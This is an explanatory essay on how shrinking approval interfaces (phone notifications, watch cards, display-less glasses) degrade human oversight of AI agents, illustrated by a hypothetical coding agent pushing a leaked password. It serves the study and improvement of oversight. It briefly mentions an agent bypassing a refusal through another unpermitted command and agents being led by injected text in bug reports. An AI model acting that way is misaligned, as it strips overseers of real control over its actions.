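# How shrinking the review interface changes human oversight of AI actions

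## What does approving an AI's action involve?

Human oversight of AI means that a person supervises an AI system and can influence what it does. One common form is approval, in which the system proposes an action and waits for a person to allow or refuse it. Approval has become an everyday task with the spread of AI agents, which can take actions such as running commands or sending messages as well as answer questions. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, explains that a chatbot can help word an email reply, while an agent could in theory take in a colleague's message, work out what the user might want to say, and send the answer itself.

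An agent can also delete files, spend money or publish something private. Its makers therefore usually have it stop before certain actions and send an approval request, a message asking a person to allow or refuse the action. The review interface is everything the person uses to see the proposed action and respond to it. For an agent working on a programmer's computer, the obvious review interface is a window on that computer. Increasingly, it is a phone notification or a watch face, with room for a line or two.

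Engineers worked on this division of labour, which they call supervisory control, long before language models existed. A machine acts, while a person sets goals, watches and intervenes. In a 1992 book, MIT engineering professor Thomas Sheridan defined it as an arrangement in which operators instruct a computer from time to time and continually receive information from it, while the computer runs the process by itself. In some plants the machinery runs continuously and an operator occasionally checks and adjusts it, while in others a machine carries out one instruction, reports back and waits for the next. Coding agents work in both ways, often within the same hour. But someone supervising an agent from a phone receives information only when a message arrives, not continually, and learns only what the message contains.

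### One request on three screens

Suppose a programmer has told a coding agent to repair the login page of an online shop. The programmer keeps the shop's code in a repository, a folder that stores the history of every change. The agent has finished the repair on a branch named `fix-login`, a parallel version of the code that leaves the main one unchanged. The branch is on the programmer's own computer. The agent needs permission to push it, which means copying it to a server from which other people can fetch it, so it sends an approval request.

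While testing, the agent wrote the password for the shop's customer database into one of the files it proposes to push. The repository on the server is public, so if the push goes through, anyone on the internet can read the password.

At a desktop, the programmer sees the changed lines (called a diff), the name of the branch, and the destination, `acme/shop`, labeled "public". The password is on one of perhaps two hundred lines in the diff, and the programmer can find it with some care.

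On a phone, a card shows only the command, `git push origin fix-login`. Git is the program that manages the repository, and `origin` is the computer's saved nickname for the server's address. The watch shows the words "push a branch" and two buttons, Allow and Don't Allow.

At least one product already lets people approve an AI's actions from a watch. Sesh's *Remote control for every coding agent*, the product page of an app that connects phones and watches to coding agents, shows an iPhone lock screen with a request to push a branch, Deny and Allow buttons, and the caption "Allow it without unlocking." Beside it, an Apple Watch shows a similar request with the same two buttons.

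| What the reviewer can see | Desktop | Phone card | Watch or lock screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of action | yes | yes | yes |
| Name of the branch | yes | yes | no |
| Options in the command, such as overwriting the server's history | yes | yes | no |
| Destination | full name | nickname only | no |
| Whether the destination is public | yes | no | no |
| Changed lines | yes | no | no |

The reviewer loses the most information in the step from desktop to phone card. The card leaves out both the password and the destination that makes it dangerous, since `origin` may stand for a company's private server or a public page, and the command is the same either way. A careful reader can still catch other faults, such as the wrong branch name or the option `--force`, which can overwrite work already on the server.

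The watch removes those clues too. It shows identical cards for a harmless push and one that leaks the password, so even the most attentive reviewer would need more evidence to tell them apart. On the desktop, the evidence is on the screen, but a tired programmer may scroll past it, and better habits could help with that.

### Four ways for an interface to shrink

Bandwidth here means how much relevant evidence reaches the reviewer for each decision and how much the reviewer can send back. It depends on the display area, the detail shown, the time available and the possible replies. Any of these can shrink while the others stay the same.

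Display area is the most obvious thing to shrink in a review interface, but a large display can show very little and a small one can show a full diff. On a Mac, Sesh opens a bubble in the corner of the screen when an agent needs an answer. The bubble has much the same content as the watch: the agent wants to push a branch, and the buttons are Don't Allow and Allow. A programmer at a large monitor may still decide based on a handful of words. On an iPhone, the same app lets the programmer read the diff and comment on a single line. Cursor, a company that makes a coding agent and an editor to go with it, also puts full diffs on the phone, though it reserves full-width file diffs for the iPad. A smaller display certainly makes reading take more effort, since two hundred lines that fill a few screens on a monitor take a lot of scrolling on a phone.

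The time available for a review depends partly on the software and partly on where the person is when the request arrives. Even if an agent can wait all night for an answer, someone who gets the request on a station platform may give it only three seconds.

The choice of replies matters because the right one is often neither of the two offered. In the example, the programmer would want to tell the agent to take the password out and then push, but neither button can say that. Clicking Don't Allow stops the leak but doesn't tell the agent what was wrong, so the agent may well ask to push the same branch again.

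This list deliberately leaves out attention because it belongs to the reviewer, who can be attentive or inattentive whatever the card shows. The interface does affect attention, since nobody studies an empty card, but a study doesn't measure attention just by changing the interface.

### Where people now give these approvals

Programmers were early users. Anthropic's *Continue local sessions from any device with Remote Control* describes how the Claude phone app connects to a session of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, on the user's own machine. The files and tools stay on the computer, and the phone is "just a window into that local session." When the setting "Push when Claude decides" is on, the model chooses when to notify the user, typically when a long task has finished or when it needs a decision to continue. The system being supervised therefore chooses when its supervisor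 looks, whereas Sheridan's operators had a stream of readings.

Anthropic warns that Focus modes on an iPhone and aggressive battery saving on Android can delay notifications. Approval requests can also pile up, since one computer in the feature's server mode can run up to 32 sessions at once by default.

When Remote Control was new, the software developer Willison reported in *Claude Code Remote Control* that he had to approve each new action, because the option to switch off permission checks seemed to have no effect. According to Anthropic's documentation of December 2026, users can now also choose from the phone app how much Claude may do before it has to ask. For a session on the user's own computer, the app offers four modes, Manual, Accept edits, Plan and Auto, but not the mode that bypasses permissions altogether. Changing the mode is a larger decision than answering a single request,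 because one tap can settle an afternoon's requests in advance.

Other companies offer much the same. GitHub lets users of its command-line agent answer permission requests from GitHub Mobile after they leave their desks. OpenAI's *Working on your phone* describes Remote, a feature that lets users review, approve and start tasks on a connected computer from a phone.

In Cursor's phone app, review happens mainly at the end of the job, when the user reads the agent's finished changes and can merge them into the main code. The lock screen tracks up to eight agents. Cursor says the app has no editor, terminal or file browser, so a reviewer can read every line the agent changed but can't browse the files for the surrounding code. Reviewers need that code to catch many errors, because a changed line may look sensible until they read the function that calls it.

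Personal agents send approval requests to people who have never seen a diff. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI extended its agents, called Dots, to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less. The dot notices the sale, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request "once you approve." OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* adds that users choose what a dot may do on its own and can pause it at any time. The agent has read the policy and the user probably hasn't, and how much of the policy appears in the approval request depends on the agent and its designers.

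*OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) describes a fuller procedure for purchases, in which the user reviews the items and the total, picks a card, and then approves with a security check such as Face ID or a fingerprint. The items and the total are most of what a person needs to judge a purchase. The fingerprint shows who approved it, which matters if someone else has picked up the phone, but not whether they read the list. Steele also notes that OpenAI intends to give the agents more control over time, so this procedure may be temporary.

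Meta launched a personal agent, Muse, in September 2026. Users reach it through a separate app or WhatsApp, and Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes it as an agent that acts proactively and suggests ideas. In *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse*, Schenck (2026) explains that Muse plans how to carry out a request and proceeds once authorised, while a second agent, Sentinel, helps ensure that Muse does nothing online without the user's approval. This guards against Muse exceeding its permission, but does not protect users who gave permission without understanding it.

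News of a still smaller interface came two weeks after the launch. In *Meta's Muse AI agent is coming to its AI glasses*, Shanklin (2026) describes the prospect of booking a flight while jogging. Some of Meta's glasses have no display, so they could only speak an approval request. A jogger who hears a price and a departure time may well miss that the ticket is non-refundable, or the voice might not mention it.

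### What makes an approval meaningful

People who supervise reliable machines come to rely on them. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's output despite contrary evidence or to stop looking for such evidence. It leads to omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the machine did not report it, and commission errors, in which they act on the machine's wrong advice.

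Both errors can occur when a programmer approves the push. An approval request is a piece of advice, since the agent presents the action as the right next step. A programmer who has the password in plain view and allows the push anyway, because the agent is usually right, makes a commission error. One who never opens the diff, assuming that the agent would have flagged a password, makes an omission error. Omission errors are more likely on the watch, because the diff is on another device. If nobody could have reached the evidence, the mistake comes from a lack of information rather than bias.

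In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) mainly ask when oversight works at all. They argue that its main purpose is to reduce risk, and derive four conditions that the overseer must meet: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. They treat automation bias as one of several obstacles and point out that it is partly rational, because when a system nearly always works well, a person with other things to do benefits from attending to those instead.

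Causal power is the ability to change the system's behavior or its effects. Sterz and colleagues contrast it with "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or an objection that the workplace ignores by default. Don't Allow on a watch is a real option if it keeps the branch off the server, but it comes close to a pseudo-option if the agent can still upload the same files with another command that needs no permission.

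Epistemic access means knowing enough for the purpose about what the system is doing, what the risks are, which interventions exist and what they would do. A shrinking interface damages this condition first. The desktop view meets it for a programmer who can read code. The phone card gives enough knowledge to catch a few errors, such as a wrong branch, and the watch almost none, unless the programmer already knows what is on the branch and where it is going. For example, someone who read the diff at the desk ten minutes ago can reasonably approve the push on a watch, provided the agent has changed nothing since.

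Self-control means that overseers can decide on any of the available courses of action and follow through. It includes the ability to stay attentive, which is difficult in uneventful jobs. The paper's example is overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, where a normal person's mind wanders. A fast decision can still qualify. In another of the paper's examples, a worker who hits a stop button by reflex, milliseconds before a robot injures a colleague, counts as being in control. Speed alone therefore doesn't disqualify a tap on a watch, but that worker can see the robot, while someone approving an action on a watch may not see what it will affect.

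An overseer has fitting intentions if they want to do the job properly. Sterz and colleagues describe a role conflict that applies quite strongly to AI agents. A manager who must hire the best candidate and also guard against unfairness in the hiring software has two aims that can conflict. Similarly, the programmer who approves the push usually also wants the login page fixed by the evening, so every refusal delays their own work.

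On this account, someone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for reducing the risk, and someone who also has the right intentions is an effective overseer. A reviewer on a small screen who could not have known about the password was therefore not, in this sense, responsible for keeping it off the internet, although the log will record that they approved the push. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) uses the phrase "moral crumple zone", coined by the researcher Madeleine Elish, for a person who absorbs the blame that would otherwise fall on the system.

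The conditions are based on argument rather than experiment. The paper that proposes them acknowledges that words such as "sufficient" are vague, but defends this because a factory robot and a university admissions tool need different degrees of oversight. The conditions also describe a person in an oversight role, whereas a phone user answers one request at a time. A narrower test is more useful for a single request. An approval is meaningful if the person could have seen the error, had the time and knowledge to judge it, and could have stopped the action.

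That test leaves out intentions because a screen can do little about them. It also leaves out results, unlike the European Union paper, which defines meaningful oversight as involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions. Judging by results is unreliable because most of what a good agent proposes is harmless. A person who taps Allow without looking will be right nearly every time, and their record will look just like a careful reviewer's until the agent proposes an action that leaks a password.

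### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law sets similar conditions. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools." The safeguards must match the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The people in charge of oversight must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, spot anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar.

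On a watch card, a reviewer keeps almost all of the power to refuse an action but loses much of the understanding that the list calls for. Sterz and colleagues match the powers to override and to stop with causal power and self-control, and the duties about understanding and interpretation with epistemic access. A designer who looks mainly for the override button could miss the loss of understanding and conclude that a watch does rather well.

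They also find a gap in the article, which covers the system's output but does not mention its input. The gap is wide for agents. An agent may propose a push because of a sentence it read in a bug report or on a web page, and a reviewer who sees only the resulting command cannot tell.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, criticize the Act's clause on automation bias, arguing that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The running example supports their argument, because even a programmer who knows all about automation bias cannot find a password on a card that says only "push a branch."

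The Act requires more than one reviewer for one use of AI, which is identifying people remotely by their biometric data. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, though the law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

None of this is binding yet. An amending regulation, signed on 8 July 2026 and published on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, makes Article 14 apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products of Annex I. An agent that pushes code or asks a shop for a refund would be high-risk only if it served one of the listed purposes, such as selecting job applicants. The legislators do expect some agents to be high-risk, since the amendment's codes for the bodies that certify high-risk systems include one for emerging technologies,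 "including Agentic AI." Systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply will be covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

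## How does a smaller view lead to missed errors?

A reviewer can miss a harmful action on a small screen because the evidence is missing, takes too long to reach, or is harder to pick out. These failures look alike afterwards because in each case the reviewer tapped Allow on an action they should have refused, but they need different remedies. The calculations below use invented inputs, not measurements of real reviewers, to show how each mechanism works.

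### When the card leaves out the evidence

Two rates describe how well a reviewer performs. The hit rate is the share of bad actions the reviewer refuses, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good actions they refuse. A useful reviewer has a high hit rate and a low false-alarm rate.

The watch shows the same card for a harmless push and one that leaks the password, so however the programmer decides what to refuse, they would refuse both kinds equally often. Their hit rate (the share of leaking pushes they refuse) therefore equals their false-alarm rate (the share of harmless pushes they refuse).

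Suppose 10 of 1,000 pushes leak a password. A programmer who refuses one card in five stops about 2 leaks and blocks 198 harmless pushes. One who refuses half the cards stops about 5 leaks and blocks 495 harmless pushes. In both cases, only one refusal in a hundred stops a leak, which is no better than refusing pushes at random. Reading the card more carefully doesn't help unless the programmer already knows what is on the branch.

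The phone card is an intermediate case. Suppose 3 of the 10 harmful pushes use the `--force` option, no harmless push does, and the other 7 look just like harmless ones. A perfect reader would refuse those 3 and could only guess about the rest, so the highest hit rate anyone can reach on this card without blocking harmless pushes is 30%.

The mathematician David Blackwell proved a general version of this argument in 1951. One report is a garbling of another if someone could produce it from the other without knowing more about the facts, by deleting parts, blurring them or adding random noise. Blackwell showed that no ideal decision-maker, whatever their aims, can expect to do better with the garbled report than with the original. For example, a programmer at the desktop could cover everything except the words that the watch shows and decide exactly as the watch wearer would. The programmer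 can also use many other strategies, so they can't be worse off at the desktop.

Blackwell also proved the converse, that if one report is at least as good as another for every possible decision, the other must be a garbling of it. Suppose a phone card shows the programmer that the agent got the idea for the push from a stranger's bug report, and the desktop view doesn't. The card is then not a garbling of the desktop view, so it will serve the reviewer better for some decisions. A password scanner's warning would add no new information if the scanner uses only the diff already shown on the desktop, though it could save a real reviewer the search. Garbling is also harmless when the card drops only details that have no bearing on the decision.

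Real reviewers can miss errors even when the evidence is available. Unlike Blackwell's decision-maker, they need time and effort to read, they get tired, and they may not read everything.

### When a check seems to cost more than it is worth

Suppose the phone app does include the full diff, a couple of taps and a lot of scrolling away. The programmer now has to decide whether to open it. A simple model of that decision says that checking pays when

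p × q × L > effort

where p is the chance that the action is harmful, q is the chance that a check would find the harm, and L is the loss if nobody finds it. Measuring the loss in time puts both sides in the same unit.

Suppose 1% of the AI's actions are wrong, a check catches 80% of errors, and each missed error takes 60 minutes to clean up. A check then saves about 29 seconds on average. If checking takes 15 seconds on the desktop and 60 seconds on the phone, the programmer saves time by checking only on the desktop. Their hit rate on the phone therefore falls from 80% to zero, even though they are no lazier there and the same evidence is available.

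With these figures, checking at a desk is worthwhile if more than about one push in 190 is harmful, while checking on the phone is worthwhile only if more than about one in 48 is. If an agent's error rate is between the two, its pushes get a proper review only when the user is at a desk. When the stakes are high enough, checking is worthwhile on either device. For example, if a leak creates ten hours of work, a check is worth nearly five minutes of the programmer's time.

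How much reviewers check depends on the loss they perceive. Much of the harm from a leaked customer database falls on the customers, so a programmer who considers only their own lost time will check too little. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) presents a model for choosing when a user should confirm an agent's steps, and this model also counts only time. The paper proposes adding money and risk in future versions, and exploring mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems.

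The idea that people weigh whether to check an AI, rather than trusting it by reflex, owes much to *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke et al., 2022). Earlier experiments had found that people accept an AI's wrong answers just as often when it explains them, and some researchers had concluded that this was inherent to human thinking. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected instead that checking the explanations in those experiments took about as much effort as doing the task unaided.

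In one study, 731 online participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. People accepted more wrong suggestions on medium mazes than on easy ones. In the hardest mazes, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the AI's proposed route was highlighted, because they could see where it went through a wall, but highlighting made no clear difference in the easy and medium mazes. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the researchers raised the bonus for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents.

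In the comparison closest to a small screen, some participants saw a route drawn on the maze, while others got the same route as a list of words, such as "left, left, up, right, down". Those with the list accepted more wrong answers than those who saw the drawing, and did no better than people who had no explanation. Since both forms contained the same information, the effort of using it must have mattered. The list may have put people off checking, or they may have tried to check and lost their place, which would be a fall in q.

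More recent work mostly agrees with this account, but tests it less directly. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, who said that how closely they checked depended on the stakes, the time they had, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed studies of people using AI advice and found that features that make checking easier, such as source citations, had more reliable effects, while general warnings that the AI can make mistakes had the weakest and most mixed effects. But most of the reviewed studies recorded only whether people followed the advice, so the claim that easier checking made them check more is often a guess.

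Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, extends the model by letting the user choose how long to check as well as whether to. The longer they look, the likelier they are to find a defect, with diminishing returns. There is then an error rate below which checking isn't worth starting:

threshold = average time to find a defect ÷ (cost of a missed defect − cost of repairing a found one)

In Lijo's example, a defect takes 5 minutes to find, 10 minutes to repair and 600 minutes to deal with if it is missed, so checking is worthwhile only if the AI's defect rate is above about 0.85%. For any AI above that rate, a well-informed user who checks for the best length of time lets defects through at a rate of 0.85%. A better AI saves the user time but does not improve the finished work until it is good enough not to check at all.

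The formula gives another way to estimate the effect of a phone. If, for illustration, finding a defect took four times as long on the small screen, the threshold for checking would rise to an error rate of about 3.4%. Reviewers on a phone would then not check an agent that errs 2% of the time, so they would miss all its errors, compared with fewer than half at a desk.

This assumes the user knows how often the agent errs, which is hard to learn. Lijo calculates that someone would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors to be 95% confident that an AI's error rate is below the 0.85% threshold. He also tested the effect of a wrong belief about the error rate, using an AI reviewer rather than people. When he told the reviewer that the drafts' author made errors a tenth as often as it really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through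 in 22.5% of the briefs, up from none. He did not test the prediction that matters most for phones, that easier checking lets fewer errors through.

People may also overestimate q. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool, yet many still relied too much on the chatbot, and some used the same chatbot to check its own answer. Dissanayake and colleagues watched 36 people review a coding agent's work. The reviewers readily caught defects that made a visible test fail, but often missed silent ones while feeling highly confident. Some ran generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, so the checks took time and provided little more than reassurance. Others misread the evidence when they had it.

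### When bad actions are harder to tell from good ones

A programmer may scroll through the whole diff and still mistake the password for an ordinary line of test code. Signal detection theory describes such errors. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who must detect an AI's inaccurate or unfair outputs.

In the theory, each approval request arouses some amount of suspicion in the reviewer. The amounts form a bell curve for harmless requests and another, with a higher average, for harmful ones. The curves overlap because some harmless requests look odd and some harmful ones look routine. The reviewer refuses any request that arouses more suspicion than a threshold called the criterion.

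Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. Moving the threshold does not change it. A nervous reviewer and a relaxed one may have the same d′, but the nervous one refuses more requests of both kinds. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies the theory to people checking AI-assisted work, the formula is

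d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. A false-alarm rate of 3% corresponds to −1.88 and a hit rate of 73% to +0.62, so a reviewer with those rates has a d′ of 2.5.

Suppose a reviewer handles 1,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful, and always sets the threshold to refuse 3% of the harmless ones. The table compares a clear display, with a d′ of 2.5, to a poor one, with a d′ of 1.0. With a d′ of 0, harmful and harmless actions look the same, as they do on the watch.

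| 1,000 actions, 10 harmful | d′ = 2.5 | d′ = 1.0 | d′ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 73% | 19% | 3% |
| Harmful actions refused | 7.3 | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| Harmful actions allowed | 2.7 | 8.1 | 9.7 |
| Good actions refused | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Share of refusals that stop harm | 20% | 6% | 1% |

Overall accuracy barely reflects any of this. The reviewer makes the right decision 96.8% of the time with the clear display and 96.2% with the poor one, while someone who allows everything would be right 99% of the time. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes the related point that research on AI assistance often reports accuracy and agreement with the AI, which can't show whether a design has changed people's threshold.

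The reviewer with the poor display could compensate by becoming more suspicious, but to get back to a hit rate of 73%, they would have to refuse about 350 of the 990 good actions.

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* also gives a formula for the best threshold, which depends on how rare errors are and how much time is lost to each kind of mistake. Suppose a missed error wastes 60 minutes, a needless refusal wastes one, and harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1. The reviewer should then refuse when the evidence is at least 99 ÷ 60, or 1.65, times as likely to come from a harmful action as from a harmless one. With a d′ of 2.5, a reviewer following this rule catches 85% of the harmful actions and blocks 73 harmless ones. With a d′ of 1.0, the reviewer catches half and blocks 157. Adjusting the threshold therefore helps the reviewer catch some of the errors that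 would otherwise be missed on the smaller display, but with about twice as many needless refusals as at a d′ of 2.5.

*Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* reports two online experiments in which participants checked information that an AI had extracted. Their error detection changed both with what the researchers told them beforehand and with how the information was presented. One likely cause of a lower d′ (the ability to tell errors from correct output) on a phone is that the reviewer sees a diff in pieces and has to remember a line near the top while judging one near the bottom. Researchers who study control rooms call this loss of overview the keyhole effect.

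### Why people miss rare errors

Harmful proposals from a good agent are rare, and people are worse at finding things that seldom appear. In 2005 the psychologists Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search cluttered images, somewhat like airport baggage scans. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

Two years later, Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* showed that some of these misses happened because people pressed the wrong key. Its 20 participants looked for tools among pictures of toys, birds, clothes and fruit. When tools appeared in 2% of the pictures, people missed 31% of the tools. Participants who could press a key to correct their previous answer missed only 10%. They had often seen the tool but had already pressed "absent" out of habit. This suggests giving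 users a few seconds to undo a tap on Allow, provided the agent waits that long before it pushes. Wolfe's group replied in 2009 that people often miss some types of rare target even when they can correct themselves.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before they reported one, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets (d′) showed no reliable change. The effect was about as large in professionals as in novices. The average shift may be somewhat overestimated, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts.

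Reviewers can miss many more errors just by requiring stronger evidence before they refuse an action. If the reviewer with a d′ of 2.5 starts refusing only 2 in every 1,000 good actions instead of 30, their hit rate falls from 73% to about 35%, even though they can tell good actions from bad ones as well as before.

The shift was larger when people learned after each image whether they had been right. People who approve an agent's actions get somewhat similar feedback, because nearly everything they allow turns out fine, which seems to confirm that they were right to allow it. The shift is different from habituation, in which people pay less attention to a message after seeing it many times without consequence, but the same run of harmless requests could cause both.

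A newer experiment suggests that inattention plays a larger role. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people each search 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. After a quarter of the searches, they asked whether the person had been thinking about the task. Mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses when targets were rare. It also made people report more targets that weren't there, which suggests they were less able to tell whether a target was present, not just more reluctant to report one. But statistical models without a direct effect of rarity performed only slightly better than models with one, and Dewis and colleagues conclude that rarity probably also has a direct effect.

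All these tasks involve glancing at a picture and answering within seconds. The effect of rarity may be weaker in slower tasks, such as reading a diff. Fleck and Mitroff cite a study of radiologists, who spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, that found rarity had no significant effect on their accuracy. Approving an action from a lock screen is much more like the picture searches, and the errors may be rarer than the targets in most laboratory studies. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game about spotting illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

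### When a shorter view helps

Removing information can improve real reviewers' decisions because their time and attention are limited, though it could never improve those of Blackwell's ideal reader. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people checking an agent that operates a computer. The display listed the agent's steps with summaries in between, and participants missed small errors with large effects. Such a display can make the one important line hard to find even when it contains all the evidence.

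In the checking model, a short card can catch more errors than the full diff because it is quick enough to be worth reading. Suppose the full diff takes 60 seconds to read on a phone, and a programmer who reads it finds the harmful line half the time. With the earlier figures for risk and loss, that check is worth only 18 seconds, so the programmer skips it. If the card instead shows four selected lines, which take 5 seconds to read and reveal the harm 65% of the time, the check is worth 23 seconds. The programmer does it, and the chance of finding the harm rises from zero to 65%. In most of the remaining 35% of cases, the selection left out the harmful line, so the programmer is no better off than someone with a watch.

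Vasconcelos and colleagues got a similar result with mazes. In one version, the drawn route stopped where the AI had gone through a wall. People saw less of the route than with full highlighting but did no worse. Another version showed the whole route but turned it blue after the wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. However, the experimenters knew where each error was. Software that picks lines from a diff has to find the suspicious ones first, and if it could do that perfectly, a person would have little left to review.

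### What each remedy can fix

If the card lacks the evidence needed to spot an error, the only remedies are to add it or to send the reviewer somewhere that has it. Training, warnings and greater vigilance don't supply the missing evidence. At most, they teach people to refuse such cards or to wait and review them at a desk.

When checking takes too much effort, the designer can make the evidence faster to reach, for example by opening the diff at the changed lines. An employer can also raise the reward for catching errors, as the maze experimenters did with their bonus. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when finding them earned a larger reward, although rarity had a stronger effect than reward.

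It is harder to make people better at telling bad actions from good. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven ways of reducing misses of rare targets, including forcing slower answers and having two people search together. Only one worked, which was inserting bursts of frequent targets and telling people whether they had found them. It also raised false alarms, as one would expect if it made people readier to report a target without making them better at telling targets from other items. Planted errors, which are known bad actions inserted among real ones, may have the same limit. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting such test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

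Making people think harder can also fail to improve oversight. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, physicians who were required to make their own assessment when using a diagnostic AI were no better at overseeing it than the others. The paper suggests that physicians may find malfunctions hard to detect, and recommends that the AI give them relevant cues, such as signs of its uncertainty.

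A designer can find out which problem a card has by testing it with skilled reviewers who have plenty of time and a good reward for each error they catch. If they still refuse good and bad actions at the same rate, the evidence isn't on the card. If they do well in the test but badly in ordinary use, the card has enough evidence, and the designer should look at how long it takes to read and how often it appears.

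## What did airline cockpits show about approving a machine's proposals?

Airline pilots were approving a computer's plans long before anyone approved an AI agent's. A modern airliner's flight management computer works out a route and flies the aircraft along it through the autopilot. When an air traffic controller changes the route, a pilot enters the change, reads the computer's revised plan, and presses a key to activate it. Olson (2001) explains in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* that the computer can show only a very small part of its data at once. Pilots must realise that they need a figure and remember which page it is on.

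Psychologists and engineers have studied how pilots review a machine's proposals since the 1990s. Their experiments vary the evidence, the time and the display, so they help separate the effects of factors that change together when people review on a phone.

### An aid that is usually right

The psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues tested whether people miss more events when a machine helps them watch. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students at a simple flight simulator. The students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker on a map. There were 100 such events over eight runs of about eight minutes each.

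Half the students had an automated aid, a panel on the same screen that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told them that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and the map were always right. The aid failed to announce six events and gave instructions that the instruments contradicted for another six.

On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while those without it missed 0.18 (3%). These misses were omission errors.

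Commission errors were even more common. On average, students followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65%. Only one student followed none of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) argued that the gap between the two groups should cause alarm about cockpit design. The full scores are more mixed because the aid also helped people respond to events they would otherwise have missed.

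| Average number of correct responses | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 events that the aid did not announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 events on which the aid was wrong | 2.1 | about 6 (implied by the totals) |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Overall, people did better with the aid. Based on these figures, if people behaved the same way at other error rates and every mistake counted equally, the aid would be worth having as long as it failed on fewer than about one event in five. If a mistake made when the aid failed were ten times as harmful as any other mistake, that limit would drop to about one event in 40.

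The 12 events on which the aid failed matter most for approvals, because an approval step is meant to catch a machine's failures. People working alone handled nearly all 12 correctly, while people with the aid handled fewer than six correctly.

A small display or missing evidence can't explain this, because the gauges, the map and the aid's messages shared one 14-inch monitor, and checking took only a glance. The students also didn't think the aid was infallible. On average they guessed that it announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds, although this correlation can't show which came first.

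Professional pilots made the same kinds of error. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) had pilots of computerised airliners fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed or gave misleading information. When a false warning indicated an engine fire, pilots generally shut the engine down, even though the other engine instruments did not support the warning.

Mosier and colleagues found that pilots explaining their decisions afterwards were likely to "remember" cues that they would have expected to see but that had not been there. A reviewer's memory of what was on the screen may therefore be unreliable evidence when investigating a bad approval. A programmer who approved the leaking push might sincerely but wrongly recall checking the destination.

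### Approving a change to the flight

Engineers call it management by consent when a machine proposes an action and may not carry it out until a person agrees. An agent's approval request works the same way, so the closest precedent in aviation is an experiment by Olson and Sarter (2001), reported in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight simulated descents while responding to clearances (a controller's instructions about where and how to fly). Each descent contained a different conflict that should have led the pilot to refuse or intervene.

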